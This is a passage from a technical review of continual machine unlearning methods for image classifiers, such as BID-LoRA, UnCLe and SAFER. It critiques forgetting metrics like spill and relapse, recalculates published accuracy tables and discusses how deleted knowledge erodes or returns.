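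Fang and colleagues use this measure to assess their own method, LOFT, which filters the network's internal features without changing its weights. LOFT's objective includes a term for the classes from earlier steps, which the competing methods don't use in this experiment. Its low accuracy on earlier classes (0.07% after step 4) is therefore partly due to this extra information. The measure also averages over all earlier steps, so it could still stay low if the network began to recognize a single forgotten class again.

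The unlearning accuracy of Huang and colleagues is stricter. It records the highest accuracy that each deleted class reaches at any point from its deletion to the end of the sequence, and averages these maxima. If $U$ is the set of deleted classes and the model deletes class $c$ at step $u_c$, then

$$\mathrm{UA} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{c\in U}\ \max_{t \ge u_c} a_{t,c}.$$

In the example, the maxima for A, B, C and D are 20%, 30%, 2% and 0%. Their average is 13%, more than twice the final average of 6%, because class B counts at 30% even though it later fell to 2%. Using the maximum is reasonable for privacy, since somebody could have copied or queried the model while B was still recognisable. But a class's maximum can rise and never fall as the sequence continues, so longer tests tend to give worse scores even when accuracy only fluctuates at random.

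### Spill and relapse

None of these averages isolates the effect of a single deletion on everything else. Adhikari and colleagues proposed spill for this purpose. If operation $u$ deletes task $f$, its spill is

$$S_u = \sum_{j\neq f}\big|a_{u-1,j} - a_{u,j}\big|.$$

If we count each class in the example as a task and leave out the class that enters at each step, the four steps have spills of 6, 16, 43 and 27. Step 3 has the largest spill, but 24 of its 43 points come from class B falling from 30% to 6%, which is an improvement because the model was supposed to forget B. Classes D and E, which the model should keep, account for only 12 points. The sum also tends to grow with the number of tasks, which makes tests of different sizes hard to compare.

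Applying spill to a sliding window has another problem. Adhikari and colleagues perform learning and deletion separately, so they can measure accuracy immediately before and after a deletion. A BID-LoRA step does both at once, so its spill would include any damage from learning the new classes.

Relapse compares a task's accuracy right after its deletion, at operation $u$, with its accuracy at the end of the sequence, $e$:

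$$P_j = \big|a_{u,j} - a_{e,j}\big|.$$

Relapse is meant to detect the return of deleted knowledge, but because it uses an absolute value, it counts a late fall the same as a rise of equal size. In the example, class A rises from 2% to 20% and has a relapse of 18. Class B falls from 30% to 2% and has a relapse of 28, so class A gets the better score even though it is the class that came back.

This happens in the published results too. BadTeacher is an unlearning method that makes the model imitate an untrained network on the forget data. On Permuted-MNIST, a set of digit-recognition tasks that each scramble the pixels differently, BadTeacher's average relapse is 30.51, the worst of the seven methods with a score. But its average accuracy on the deleted tasks ends at 10.20%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

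These two numbers show that about two thirds or more of BadTeacher's relapse came from tasks whose accuracy kept falling after their deletion, rather than from deleted knowledge returning. A task that ends at 10% can have risen by at most ten points, because accuracy can't start below zero. Rises can account for at most 10.20 points of the average relapse, so falls must account for at least the other 20.31. This fits a remark by Adhikari and colleagues about a different dataset, TinyImageNet, where BadTeacher's accuracy on one deleted task didn't fall fully until the next deletion. Slow forgetting is still a fault, especially if the law requires prompt deletion, but it is different from regaining deleted knowledge.

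A low relapse can also mislead. SCRUB has a relapse of only 0.149 on Permuted-MNIST, but its accuracy on the tasks it should have kept is 9.97%. Its relapse is low because the model had stopped working and had no knowledge left to return.

Park and colleagues use signed differences to score forgetting reversal, their name for the return of deleted knowledge. Let $F_t$ be accuracy on the latest request after step $t$, and let $G_{t+1}$ be accuracy after the next step on everything deleted before that step. Their score is the average of $G_{t+1} - F_t$. The three differences in the example are 6, −19.5 and 8, which average about −1.8. Class A did return, but the late fall of class B cancels this in the average, so the score is negative, as if nothing had come back.

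A simple alternative would count only rises in accuracy, $\max(0,\, a_{e,j} - a_{u,j})$, and report accuracy right after deletion separately. Class A would then score 18 and class B would score zero. B's 30% accuracy right after deletion would show how slowly the model forgot it.

### One score for everything

It is convenient to have a single number for ranking methods, and Park and colleagues use a tug-of-war score from earlier research. For each set of data $D$, they take the difference in accuracy between the unlearned model $f_t$ and a retrained model $h_t$, subtract it from one, and multiply the results:

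$$\mathrm{ToW}(t) = \prod_{D}\Big(1 - \big|\mathrm{Acc}(D; f_t) - \mathrm{Acc}(D; h_t)\big|\Big).$$

Accuracies here are fractions, so a perfect match with retraining scores 1. The sets are the retain data, the latest forget data and, from the second step on, the data from earlier deletions. For SalUn after the second CIFAR-100 step, the retain and latest forget data alone would give a score of about 0.95, but multiplying by the factor for the earlier deleted classes lowers it to 0.79.

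For the invented example, the score needs another factor for the new class. Suppose the oracle scores 90% on every class in the window and 0% on every deleted class. At step 4, the factors are 0.88 for the retain classes, 1 for both the new and latest forget classes, and 0.92 for the earlier forget classes, which gives a score of 0.81. The score was 0.59 at step 2, mainly because class B's accuracy was still 30%. It improves between steps 2 and 4 even though overall accuracy falls by four points and class A's accuracy rises from 8% to 20%.

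The absolute value also penalises a model for doing better than retraining. In the second CIFAR-100 step, SAFER, Park and colleagues' method, had 0% accuracy on all deleted classes and 77.82% on the retain data, compared with 76.71% on the retain data for the retrained model. It scored 0.989 instead of 1 only because it was more accurate. The penalty makes sense if the aim is to imitate retraining, but most users of the office system would prefer the more accurate model.

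### Why zero and chance are different targets

Rachapudi and colleagues give two targets for forget accuracy. Their success condition allows anything up to $1/C$, the accuracy of random guessing, but when describing their metrics they say it should ideally approach zero. The right target depends on how a model that had never seen the data would perform, which varies with the test.

In the tests of Adhikari and colleagues, the model is given the ten-class task each image comes from, so random guessing would be right about 10% of the time. A score of 0% would be suspicious, because the model would have to use the image to avoid the right answer every time. They therefore rank forget accuracies by their closeness to 10%.

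In a sliding-window test, the model chooses among all its classes at once. A retrained model has never seen an example with the deleted label, so it practically never chooses that label. Park and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both report 0% accuracy for their retrained models on deleted classes. The target is therefore zero, and a pass mark of $1/C$ is lenient. With 30 classes, a model could pass while still correctly naming people whose classes were deleted in 3% of their photographs.

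The same method can therefore have very different forget accuracies in different tests without being better or worse. On CIFAR-100, UnCLe's forget accuracy is 10.00% in Adhikari and colleagues' experiment and between 0% and 1.47% in the sliding-window test, and each result is close to that test's target.

Sometimes the target is much higher than chance. Park and colleagues also trained a model to sort faces into eight age groups, then had it forget 20 people at each step. A model retrained without those people can still estimate their ages, because their age groups remain in the training data. After the first step, the retrained model was right for 73.69% of the deleted people's photographs, and SAFER came close with 71.94%. SalUn's 21.33% was too low, because such unusually poor predictions could reveal whose photographs had been deleted.

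The target score for membership inference attacks also differs between papers. Rachapudi and colleagues aim for 0.5, which means the attacker does no better than chance. Huang and colleagues report the share of deleted examples that the attacker still identifies as training data, so lower is better. Park and colleagues report the share that the attacker judges absent from the training data. Their retrained model scores 100% for deleted classes but only about 60% for deleted people.

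## What did the six-step sliding-window experiment find?

BID-LoRA had the highest average accuracy of the six methods in the sliding-window test, on both CIFAR-100 and faces, while training only about 5% of the network's weights. Rachapudi and colleagues also conclude that it loses less accuracy over repeated steps than its competitors, but their tables support this much less clearly.

### Three adapters and an escape point

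BID-LoRA freezes the network and trains low-rank adapters, as Knowledge Swapping did. The usual approach attaches one adapter to each weight matrix it changes. Rachapudi and colleagues suspect that a single adapter gradually damages old knowledge because retaining, learning and forgetting pull it in different directions, so they use three. If $W$ is a frozen weight matrix in one of the network's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of an image, its output for an input $x$ becomes

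$$h = Wx + S\,\big(B_{ret}A_{ret} + B_{new}A_{new} + B_fA_f\big)\,x,$$

where each product $BA$ is one adapter and $S$ is a scaling factor.

For each batch of training images, the method updates the retain, forget and new adapters in that order, freezing the other two each time. The new adapter minimises the classification error on the new classes. The forget adapter has a more unusual objective, called escape unlearning, which works on embeddings, the lists of numbers the network uses to represent images internally.

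Let $c_i$ be the average embedding of retain class $i$. BID-LoRA looks for the direction

$$\mathbf{d}^* = \arg\min_{\|\mathbf{d}\|=1}\ \max_i\ \mathbf{d}^\top c_i.$$

The product $\mathbf{d}^\top c_i$ measures how far class $i$ lies along the direction $\mathbf{d}$. The method finds the retain class that lies furthest along each possible direction, then chooses the direction $\mathbf{d}^*$ for which this distance is smallest. It places an escape point at $\lambda\mathbf{d}^*$ and trains the forget adapter to move every image of every forget class towards that point. If this works, all ten forget classes end up in the same place, far from the retain classes, and the network can no longer tell them apart.

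The distance to the escape point affects how well the model forgets. In a separate experiment, raising $\lambda$ from 0, which puts the point at the origin, to 10 lowered forget accuracy from 8.80% to 0.53%, while retain accuracy fell only from 78.57% to 77.14%.

The retain adapter is trained to minimise the classification error on the replay buffer. A second loss term keeps the embeddings of these images close to those from a copy of the model frozen before the update begins. This limits how far the model drifts within a step, but the copy already contains any drift from earlier steps, so the term can't undo it.

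At the end of each step, BID-LoRA merges the three adapters into $W$, and the next step starts with new ones. This keeps the three goals separate only during training, and by the end of the test the same weight matrices contain 18 merged adapters. Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) warn that naively combining many successive LoRA adapters makes them interfere with one another. Rachapudi and colleagues don't test whether this happens in BID-LoRA.

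The pseudocode also subtracts the forget adapter when merging, whereas the formula above adds it. This is probably a notation error, since subtracting a trained forget adapter would most likely undo the forgetting, yet the reported forget accuracies are close to zero. Anyone reimplementing the method would still need to find out which sign is right.

The comparison between BID-LoRA and standard LoRA doesn't establish that three adapters work better than one. BID-LoRA reached an overall accuracy of 80.05% and standard LoRA 77.88%, but BID-LoRA trained twice as many weights (5.08% of the network compared with 2.54%). In another experiment, adding weights by doubling the adapters' rank (the inner dimension of the two small matrices) from 8 to 16 raised BID-LoRA's overall accuracy from 74.15% to 78.86%. The two-point advantage over standard LoRA might therefore come from the extra weights rather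 than from using separate adapters. The comparison also gives only one set of accuracies for each method, so it can't show whether separate adapters reduce a gradual loss over many steps.

The main results use rank 8 for the retain and new adapters and rank 4 for the forget adapter. Rachapudi and colleagues say performance levels off beyond rank 8, but in their figures it levels off only from rank 16. At that rank, the method trains 8.56% of the weights. Slightly larger adapters might have done better in the six-step test.

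### Overall accuracy on CIFAR-100

The five competing methods train all of the network's weights. They are CLPU-DER++, UniCLUN, UG-CLU, UnCLe and LSF (the mnemonic-code method from *Learning with Selective Forgetting*).

On CIFAR-100, forget accuracy was below 2.5% for every method at every step, so it hardly distinguishes them. At each of the first five steps, at least two other methods had lower forget accuracy than BID-LoRA, but always by less than one percentage point. The methods differed more in overall accuracy.

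Some of the printed overall accuracies can't be right. At step 5, all five competitors have exactly the same overall accuracy as at step 3, although their retain and new accuracies have changed. UniCLUN's is 71.99%, which can't be an average of its retain accuracy (73.25%) and new accuracy (74.25%) because it is lower than both. These five figures seem to have been copied from step 3. At step 1, UnCLe's overall accuracy of 76.83% is the simple average of its retain and new accuracies, even though there are twice as many retain classes as new ones.

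The table below recalculates these six figures, which are in italics, with the correct two-to-one weighting. Bold marks the best method at each step.

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 78.89 | 75.60 | 77.64 | 78.04 | 78.44 | 79.16 | 77.96 |
| LSF | 73.55 | 72.96 | 73.75 | 74.45 | *72.29* | 68.46 | 72.58 |
| CLPU-DER++ | 70.29 | 70.04 | 74.31 | **76.94** | *71.30* | 71.83 | 72.45 |
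| UniCLUN | 73.37 | 69.72 | 71.99 | 72.46 | *73.58* | 73.33 | 72.41 |
| UG-CLU | 75.58 | 70.70 | **75.81** | 71.80 | *73.02* | 69.44 | 72.72 |
| UnCLe | ***77.36*** | 72.09 | 74.42 | 73.43 | *73.26* | 71.33 | 73.65 |
| BID-LoRA | 76.03 | **73.84** | 74.80 | 76.71 | **75.16** | **73.51** | **75.01** |

BID-LoRA's step 1 figure of 76.03% is also slightly off, since its retain and new accuracies give 76.12%, but this doesn't affect any ranking.

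The corrections change the leader at step 5 from UG-CLU to BID-LoRA. The printed table lists UG-CLU at 75.81%, but UG-CLU's retain and new accuracies give only 73.02%. After the corrections, BID-LoRA leads UniCLUN by 1.58 points. BID-LoRA also has the best six-step mean, 1.36 points above UnCLe's, and would have the best mean with the printed figures too.

The top-ranked method depends heavily on when the test stops, and four different methods lead at one or more of the six steps. UnCLe led at step 1, where a one-step test would have stopped, but finished fourth. UniCLUN was last at steps 2 and 3 but finished second, 0.18 points behind BID-LoRA. BID-LoRA came first or second at every step. Rachapudi and colleagues understate this result, claiming first or second place at only five of the six steps.

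### Overall accuracy on faces

On CASIA-Face100, every printed overall accuracy matches the retain and new accuracies to within 0.01 points, so the table needs no corrections.

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 95.65 | 96.36 | 94.85 | 96.87 | 94.58 | 95.85 | 95.69 |
| LSF | 91.75 | 88.90 | 90.87 | 92.58 | 90.42 | 91.00 | 90.92 |
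| CLPU-DER++ | 89.44 | 90.49 | 90.65 | 92.95 | 88.95 | 90.97 | 90.58 |
| UniCLUN | 90.51 | 90.58 | 91.51 | **93.51** | 89.22 | 88.72 | 90.68 |
| UG-CLU | 91.29 | 89.75 | 90.58 | 91.72 | 90.79 | 89.29 | 90.57 |
| UnCLe | 92.94 | 90.59 | **92.48** | 91.18 | 90.92 | 90.53 | 91.44 |
| BID-LoRA | **93.20** | **92.09** | 92.29 | 93.40 | **92.62** | **91.22** | **92.47** |

At step 5, LSF and UG-CLU have the same retain accuracy (89.69%), as do CLPU-DER++ and UniCLUN (87.25%). This may be a coincidence, but the CIFAR-100 table contains copied figures, so these values are worth checking against the original results.

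BID-LoRA leads at four of the six steps and is second at the other two, trailing by 0.19 and 0.11 points. Its mean is about one point above UnCLe's. The most convincing result of the experiment is that BID-LoRA came first or second at all twelve steps across two datasets and two types of network, while training about one twentieth as many weights as the other methods.

The main reservation about this comparison is that BID-LoRA was designed for pretrained transformers and some competing methods were not, which could account for some of its advantage. Rachapudi and colleagues write that LSF is incompatible with pretrained models, and that UnCLe can't be applied directly to a pretrained model such as DeiT because its hypernetwork has to learn to generate all the weights from scratch. They nevertheless report DeiT results for both methods without explaining how they adapted them.

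### How much of this could be chance?

The two main tables don't report any spread over repeated runs, so other experiments have to provide a sense of scale.

In *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) trained 75 networks from different random starts for each image task and applied each unlearning method ten times to each network. Their reported variances imply that, when the methods deleted one whole class, retain accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.30 points for Bad Teacher and 0.45 for random labels. Bad Teacher is the more relevant of the two because UniCLUN is adapted from it, as Adhikari and colleagues note. If two methods each had a standard deviation of 0.30 points, the difference between single runs of the two would have a standard deviation of about 0.42 points. BID-LoRA's final lead of 0.18 points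 on CIFAR-100 is less than half of that.

Those figures come from a single deletion on a different network. Huang and colleagues ran longer sequences on TinyImageNet and found similar standard deviations over five trials, between 0.2 and 0.6 points of final accuracy for UniCLUN and UG-CLU.

BID-LoRA's new-class accuracies are consistent with a test set of 75 images per class. For 30 classes that would be 2,250 images, and the 0.18-point gap would be about four images. UniCLUN's new-class accuracy at step 6, 83.00%, can't come from a single test on 750 images, so either the two methods had different test sets or somebody rounded the figure. Either could make a difference as large as that gap.

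On faces, BID-LoRA finishes 0.22 points ahead of LSF. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) deleted one person at a time from models that recognised 105 celebrities, and repeated this with ten random seeds. With a vision transformer, the gap in retain accuracy between the unlearned and retrained models had a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.13 points for three of the methods, about 1 and 2 points for two others, and 23 points for simple fine-tuning. A lead of 0.22 points could therefore be a real difference for a very consistent method but noise for a less consistent one, and nobody has published the variation across seeds for BID-LoRA or LSF.

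BID-LoRA's advantage in the six-step mean is more credible, because it is several times larger than the final lead and appears on both datasets. The six accuracies aren't independent, though. Each step starts from the previous model, so one lucky or unlucky update could affect every later step. Repeating the entire sequence, including the training of the starting model, would test whether the advantage is due to chance.

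### Does BID-LoRA lose less accuracy over repeated steps?

Rachapudi and colleagues report that BID-LoRA's overall accuracy fell by only 2.52 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.98 on faces between the first and last steps, compared with 3–8% for methods such as LSF and UniCLUN. They take this as evidence of low knowledge leakage. The table gives the changes for all six methods and the gap between each method and the oracle at steps 1 and 6. UnCLe's figures use its corrected accuracy.

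| Method | Change, CIFAR-100 | Gap to oracle, CIFAR-100 | Change, faces | Gap to oracle, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLPU-DER++ | +1.54 | 8.60 → 7.33 | +1.53 | 6.21 → 4.88 |
| UniCLUN | −0.04 | 5.52 → 5.83 | −1.79 | 5.14 → 7.13 |
| BID-LoRA | −2.52 | 2.86 → 5.65 | −1.98 | 2.45 → 4.63 |
| LSF | −5.09 | 5.34 → 10.70 | −0.75 | 3.90 → 4.85 |
| UnCLe | −6.03 | 1.53 → 7.83 | −2.41 | 2.71 → 5.32 |
| UG-CLU | −6.14 | 3.31 → 9.72 | −2.00 | 4.36 → 6.56 |

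The claim about UniCLUN is wrong on both datasets. UniCLUN lost almost no accuracy on CIFAR-100 and slightly less than BID-LoRA on faces. LSF did lose about 5 points on CIFAR-100, but only 0.75 on faces. CLPU-DER++ gained accuracy on both. By the measure Rachapudi and colleagues chose, BID-LoRA ranks third on CIFAR-100 and fourth on faces.

This comparison is a little unfair to BID-LoRA, because methods that start with low accuracy have less to lose. CLPU-DER++ started with the lowest accuracy on both datasets, and although it improved, it still finished behind BID-LoRA. On CIFAR-100, BID-LoRA held up much better than the two methods that started at about its level, UnCLe and UG-CLU, which each lost about 6 points.

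A comparison of only two steps also leaves out the steps in between. BID-LoRA's overall accuracy varied by 3.20 points on CIFAR-100, from 76.71% at step 4 to 73.51% at step 6, and by 2.18 points on faces, the narrowest ranges of any method. But some windows are harder than others, and UniCLUN was steadier on CIFAR-100 relative to the oracle. Its gap to the oracle's accuracy stayed between 4.86 and 5.88 points, while BID-LoRA's ranged from 1.33 to 5.65. BID-LoRA was usually much closer to the oracle than UniCLUN was, but then lost most of that advantage.

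BID-LoRA's gap to the oracle showed no clear trend over the first five steps and never exceeded 3.28 points, but it jumped to 5.65 at step 6. The gap grew for all six methods at that step, so the last window may be difficult for any model that reaches it through repeated updates. The jump could also be the start of a decline. A seventh step might have helped distinguish these explanations.

Overall accuracy also hides opposite changes in its two parts. On CIFAR-100, BID-LoRA's retain accuracy fell 7.04 points, from 75.71% to 68.67%, while its accuracy on new classes rose from 76.93% to 83.20%. Rachapudi and colleagues describe retain accuracy as stable between 70.83% and 76.00% from step 2 to step 6, but that range excludes the step 6 value, which is the lowest. On faces, retain accuracy fell by less than a point and accuracy on new faces by about four. About two thirds of the "leakage" on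 faces therefore came from people the model had just learned, so that share can't be a loss of old knowledge.

The best evidence for BID-LoRA's stability is its KL divergence from the oracle. On CIFAR-100, this stayed between 0.60 and 0.79, while UniCLUN's ranged from 0.98 to 2.58 despite its steady accuracy. BID-LoRA had the lowest average divergence on both datasets, and on faces its divergence was lower at step 6 than at step 1. So its predictions stayed fairly close to the oracle's throughout the test. Its accuracy was less steady, and on accuracy alone it has no clear lead in stability.

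### Pairing separate learning and unlearning methods

The last part of the experiment asks whether researchers need a combined method at all. Rachapudi and colleagues paired existing continual-learning methods with existing unlearning methods and ran four such pairs on the DeiT and face models:

- ER-ACE with GS-LoRA. ER-ACE uses a replay buffer and limits how much training on new classes disturbs old ones. GS-LoRA is the adapter-based unlearning method of Zhao and colleagues.
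- ER-AML, a close relative of ER-ACE, with GS-LoRA.
- DER++ with a method that damages the model's knowledge of the forget classes using noise, then repairs the rest. DER++ replays the model's earlier outputs along with the stored images.
- EWC with SalUn. EWC penalises changes to the weights that matter most for earlier tasks.

All four pairs progressively lost retain accuracy over the steps on both datasets. The results appear only in a graph, without exact figures, so readers can't compare the size of these losses with those in the main tables. Rachapudi and colleagues conclude that combining separate methods fails and that a unified framework is needed.

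The first half of this conclusion is reasonable for these four pairs, but the second half doesn't follow. All six unified methods also lost retain accuracy between steps 1 and 6 on CIFAR-100, from 2.49 points for CLPU-DER++ to 13.22 for UG-CLU. BID-LoRA had the third largest loss, at 7.04 points. Harder retain classes in the last window may explain some of these losses, but they would have affected the pairs too.

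In a broader comparison, Huang and colleagues tried each of five unlearning methods with five continual-learning partners and, for each unlearning method, kept the pair whose predictions were closest to the oracle's. In one TinyImageNet sequence, SalUn paired with DER++ finished with 74.21% accuracy on the remaining classes and 0% on the deleted ones, while UniCLUN, a unified method, finished with 70.46% and 4.80%. A well-chosen pair can therefore clearly outperform a method designed for both jobs, although choosing pairs by their closeness to the oracle gave them some advantage. UG-CLU, with 75.27%, still beat all the pairs on the remaining classes.

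## What fails over repeated steps that one step does not show?

Repeated deletion can gradually lower retain accuracy, as it did for the four method pairs Rachapudi and colleagues tested. Deleting one class can also damage others immediately, and the network may recognise deleted classes again at later steps. The whole network can also break down, and its forget accuracy then looks excellent because it recognises almost nothing.

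### UnCLe and its random sequences

Adhikari and colleagues observed all of these failures in one set of experiments. At each step, the model either learns a new task of ten classes or deletes one it has already learned, in random order. The sequences have 7 steps on 5-Tasks (five small image datasets), 15 on Permuted-MNIST and CIFAR-100, and 30 on Tiny-ImageNet. Each dataset has three sequences, and the results are averages over three runs.

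The comparison by Adhikari and colleagues includes CLPU, the separate-network method of Liu and colleagues, and six methods intended for a single deletion, which they paired with DER++ replay. Two of the six are BadTeacher and SalUn, mentioned earlier. SCRUB trains the model to disagree with its earlier self on the forget data and agree with it elsewhere. SSD weakens the weights that matter most for the forget data, JiT makes the model's outputs less sensitive to small changes in the forget images, and GKT unlearns with synthetic images.

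Their own method, UnCLe, stores no images. Its hypernetwork $\mathcal{H}$, with weights $\phi$, turns a short code $e_t$ into all the weights of a classifier for task $t$. To delete task $f$, UnCLe minimises

$$\gamma\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\|\mathcal{H}(e_f;\phi)-z_i\big\|^2+\mathcal{L}_{reg},$$

where each $z_i$ is a sample of random noise, $\gamma$ sets the strength of deletion, and $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ penalises any change in the weights generated for the tasks to be kept.

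The number of noise samples $n$ matters when deletions accumulate. With one fixed sample, the hypernetwork can memorise it, and retain accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet ended at 34.68%. As $n$ grows, the noise averages out and the objective just pulls the generated weights towards zero. Training with that objective kept retain accuracy at 55.11% but left 36.61% accuracy on the deleted tasks, and it shrinks the hypernetwork's own weights a little more with every deletion. UnCLe uses ten samples and reached 55.24% retain accuracy and 10.00% accuracy on the deleted tasks, which is chance level.

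### Damage to tasks that nobody asked to delete

Adhikari and colleagues followed one group of ten Tiny-ImageNet classes, Task 0, through all 30 steps. The model learns Task 0 at step 2, deletes eight other tasks, and then deletes Task 0 at step 22.

The first of these deletions, Task 3 at step 3, sharply lowers accuracy on Task 0 with all six adapted methods. At step 4 the model learns Task 9 and recovers part of the loss, because the buffer still holds images from Task 0. Accuracy then stays roughly level until steps 12 and 13, when two deletions in a row lower it again. It keeps falling and recovering until step 22. By then, SSD, GKT and SCRUB are already at about 10% on Task 0, so there is nothing left to delete. With UnCLe, accuracy holds steady until step 22 and then drops straight to 10%.

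The next learning step partly repairs this damage, so measuring accuracy only after that step understates it. BID-LoRA's results could understate damage in the same way, because each of its steps combines deletion with replay.

The table gives average spill (damage to other tasks at each deletion) and relapse (change in a deleted task's accuracy between its deletion and the end) for the first sequence on each dataset. Lower is better for both. CLPU has no scores.

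| Method | 5-Tasks, spill / relapse | Permuted-MNIST, spill / relapse | CIFAR-100, spill / relapse | Tiny-ImageNet, spill / relapse | Tiny-ImageNet, final retain / forget accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadTeacher | 54.62 / 1.57 | 33.05 / 30.51 | 14.61 / 23.57 | 9.32 / 8.71 | 52.79 / 15.73 |
| SCRUB | 44.67 / 0.00 | 17.50 / 0.15 | 28.02 / 0.51 | 9.45 / 0.74 | 19.48 / 10.00 |
| SalUn | 15.86 / 0.79 | 17.82 / 14.82 | 7.55 / 9.23 | 5.13 / 7.20 | 58.44 / 36.02 |
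| JiT | 63.94 / 0.34 | 35.83 / 23.73 | 12.16 / 10.73 | 7.62 / 9.34 | 57.86 / 32.70 |
| GKT | 83.08 / 1.51 | 51.86 / 5.43 | 32.96 / 16.55 | 16.36 / 9.59 | 52.44 / 11.35 |
| SSD | 79.15 / 0.66 | 51.18 / 2.59 | 30.02 / 5.80 | 14.21 / 5.83 | 39.78 / 10.37 |
| UnCLe | 0.02 / 0.54 | 0.04 / 8.70 | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.72 / 2.23 | 55.24 / 10.00 |

The formula for spill sums the changes over all the other tasks, but the printed figures look more like averages per task. On 5-Tasks, GKT's final deletion left the three remaining tasks at about 10%. If the model knew them well beforehand, their losses would total over 200 points, which alone would push the average across the sequence's two deletions above 100.

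UnCLe's clearest advantage is its spill, which is below one point on every dataset. Most of the difference does not show in the final retain accuracies on Tiny-ImageNet, where SalUn and JiT are slightly ahead of UnCLe. Six tasks remain at the end of that sequence, and the model learned five of them after the last deletion, so no deletion could have damaged those five.

Shared weights are the obvious reason that deleting one class harms others, and similar classes probably share the most. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested this on an image generator with 60 artistic styles. After they deleted the style "Abstractionism", the model lost more of its ability to produce styles whose text embeddings were closer to that of the deleted style.

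Their explanation concerns the matrices that feed the prompt into the image generator. If $E(c)$ is the embedding of concept $c$, $c^\star$ is the concept to delete and $\mathbf{A}$ is one of these matrices, then

$$\|\mathbf{A}E(c)-\mathbf{A}E(c^\star)\|\le\|\mathbf{A}\|\,\|E(c)-E(c^\star)\|.$$

Two concepts that start close together stay close after the multiplication, so changing $\mathbf{A}$ to move one tends to move the other. Lee and colleagues then removed the part of each update that would affect closely related concepts. This preserved related styles and objects better than any of their other remedies, which supports the explanation. In the office system, the people most at risk are presumably those who look like someone who has just left.

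### Small losses that add up

Damage that is barely noticeable after one deletion can become severe after several. Lee and colleagues deleted 12 styles or 12 objects one at a time with Concept Ablation, which trains the model to replace an unwanted concept with a harmless one. After the first deletion, the model still produced nearly everything it should. As deletions continued, it kept suppressing the deleted concepts but rapidly lost unrelated ones, and after 12 deletions it no longer generated meaningful pictures.

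Deleting all the concepts together, starting again from the original model, preserved far more than deleting them one after another. The researchers traced the difference to how far the weights had moved. The distance from the original weights grew with each sequential deletion but stayed nearly constant when the concepts were deleted together. More training didn't explain this, because the sequential model had still drifted much further after six concepts, when both methods had used about 2,100 weight updates.

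A standard approximation links this drift to accuracy. If $L$ is the loss on the concepts to keep, $\theta^\dagger$ the original weights and $\theta^\star$ the current ones, then

$$|L(\theta^\star)-L(\theta^\dagger)|\le\|\nabla L\|\,\|\theta^\star-\theta^\dagger\|+\tfrac12\|H\|\,\|\theta^\star-\theta^\dagger\|^2,$$

where the gradient $\nabla L$ and the curvature matrix $H$ are those at the original weights. This is only an upper limit, so a model could drift a long way in a harmless direction. Better evidence comes from the remedies. Penalising large updates, changing only the most relevant weights and merging separately edited models all reduced drift, and all improved retention.

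Woźniak and colleagues' bound shows how errors can build up over repeated steps in much simpler models. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) points out that a guarantee for a single deletion therefore doesn't carry over to a long series of deletions.

A one-step test can therefore rank methods in the wrong order. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports four consecutive deletions of news text from a language model. The basic method, SimNPO, can take an extra term that separates the model's internal representations of text to forget from those of text to keep. Higher scores mean the model retained more knowledge.

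| Method | After 1 deletion | After 4 deletions |
|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.475 | 0.298 |
| SimNPO with weak separation | 0.473 | 0.061 |
| SimNPO with strong separation | 0.423 | 0.410 |

Strong separation looks worst after one deletion but is clearly best after four. Its drawback is that its forgetting score fell from 0.839 to 0.604 over those steps, while SimNPO's rose from 0.556 to 1.000. Weak separation performs almost the same as plain SimNPO at first, then destroys most of the knowledge it should protect.

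Park and colleagues designed their study of knowledge erosion and forgetting reversal to expose this kind of decline in image classifiers. Besides the earlier CIFAR-100 and age-group tests, they used VGGFace2, a set of 100 faces, and deleted three people at each of three steps. They repeated each sequence three times with different targets.

Every method is tuned at step 1 and keeps those settings for the later steps. Some of the decline may therefore come from settings that no longer suit the changed model, though a company would probably tune its method the same way.

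On CIFAR-100, retain accuracy with SSD fell from 68.49% to 53.80% and then 37.89%, while a retrained model stayed at about 77%. SSD's results after step 3 had a standard deviation of almost 30 points, so the damage depended heavily on which classes were forgotten. With boundary shrinking, which relabels forget images as the nearest wrong class, retain accuracy fell from 63.22% to 51.72%.

Images of the same class form clusters inside the network, and Park and colleagues explain erosion as a loosening of these clusters. Repeated updates spread each cluster out or push neighbouring clusters together, until images end up on the wrong side of a boundary between classes. With NegGrad, which does nothing to protect the retain classes, the clusters were looser and less separate than in a retrained network.

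SAFER tries to keep each class's features clustered. A small encoder and decoder reconstruct each retain image's internal features, and the classifier receives the average of the original and reconstructed features. This reduces variation within a class, while a loss term pushes the classes away from their common centre so that they don't merge. SAFER's retain accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 75.69% after step 1 and 77.29% after step 3.

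### Deleted knowledge that comes back

In the last five steps of Adhikari and colleagues' Tiny-ImageNet run, the model only learns new tasks. Accuracy on the deleted Task 0 rises again during these steps with every adapted method except SCRUB, although the buffer no longer contains any Task 0 images. The researchers attribute this to new tasks that resemble Task 0 and rebuild features used for it. That is plausible, but they didn't compare similar tasks with dissimilar ones.

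Some of the high forget accuracies in the table reflect incomplete deletion more than relapse. SalUn's deleted tasks ended at 36.02% on average, and their accuracies had changed by an average of only 7.20 points since deletion, so they must have averaged at least 28.8% immediately after deletion, well above guessing. UnCLe's relapse of 8.70 on Permuted-MNIST, like BadTeacher's there, doesn't show that knowledge returned, because its deleted tasks ended at 10.00%, which is no better than guessing.

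Erased knowledge can return without retraining on its data because many unlearning methods barely change the structure that stores it. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, examined this in two-layer networks small enough to interpret directly. Each network learned to recognise several logical clauses, such as "these four inputs are all on". The researchers erased one clause, continued training on the others, and checked whether the network could again detect the erased clause in 80% of cases.

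| Erasure method | Runs in which the clause returned within 60 epochs | Distance between old and new weight patterns |
|---|---|---|
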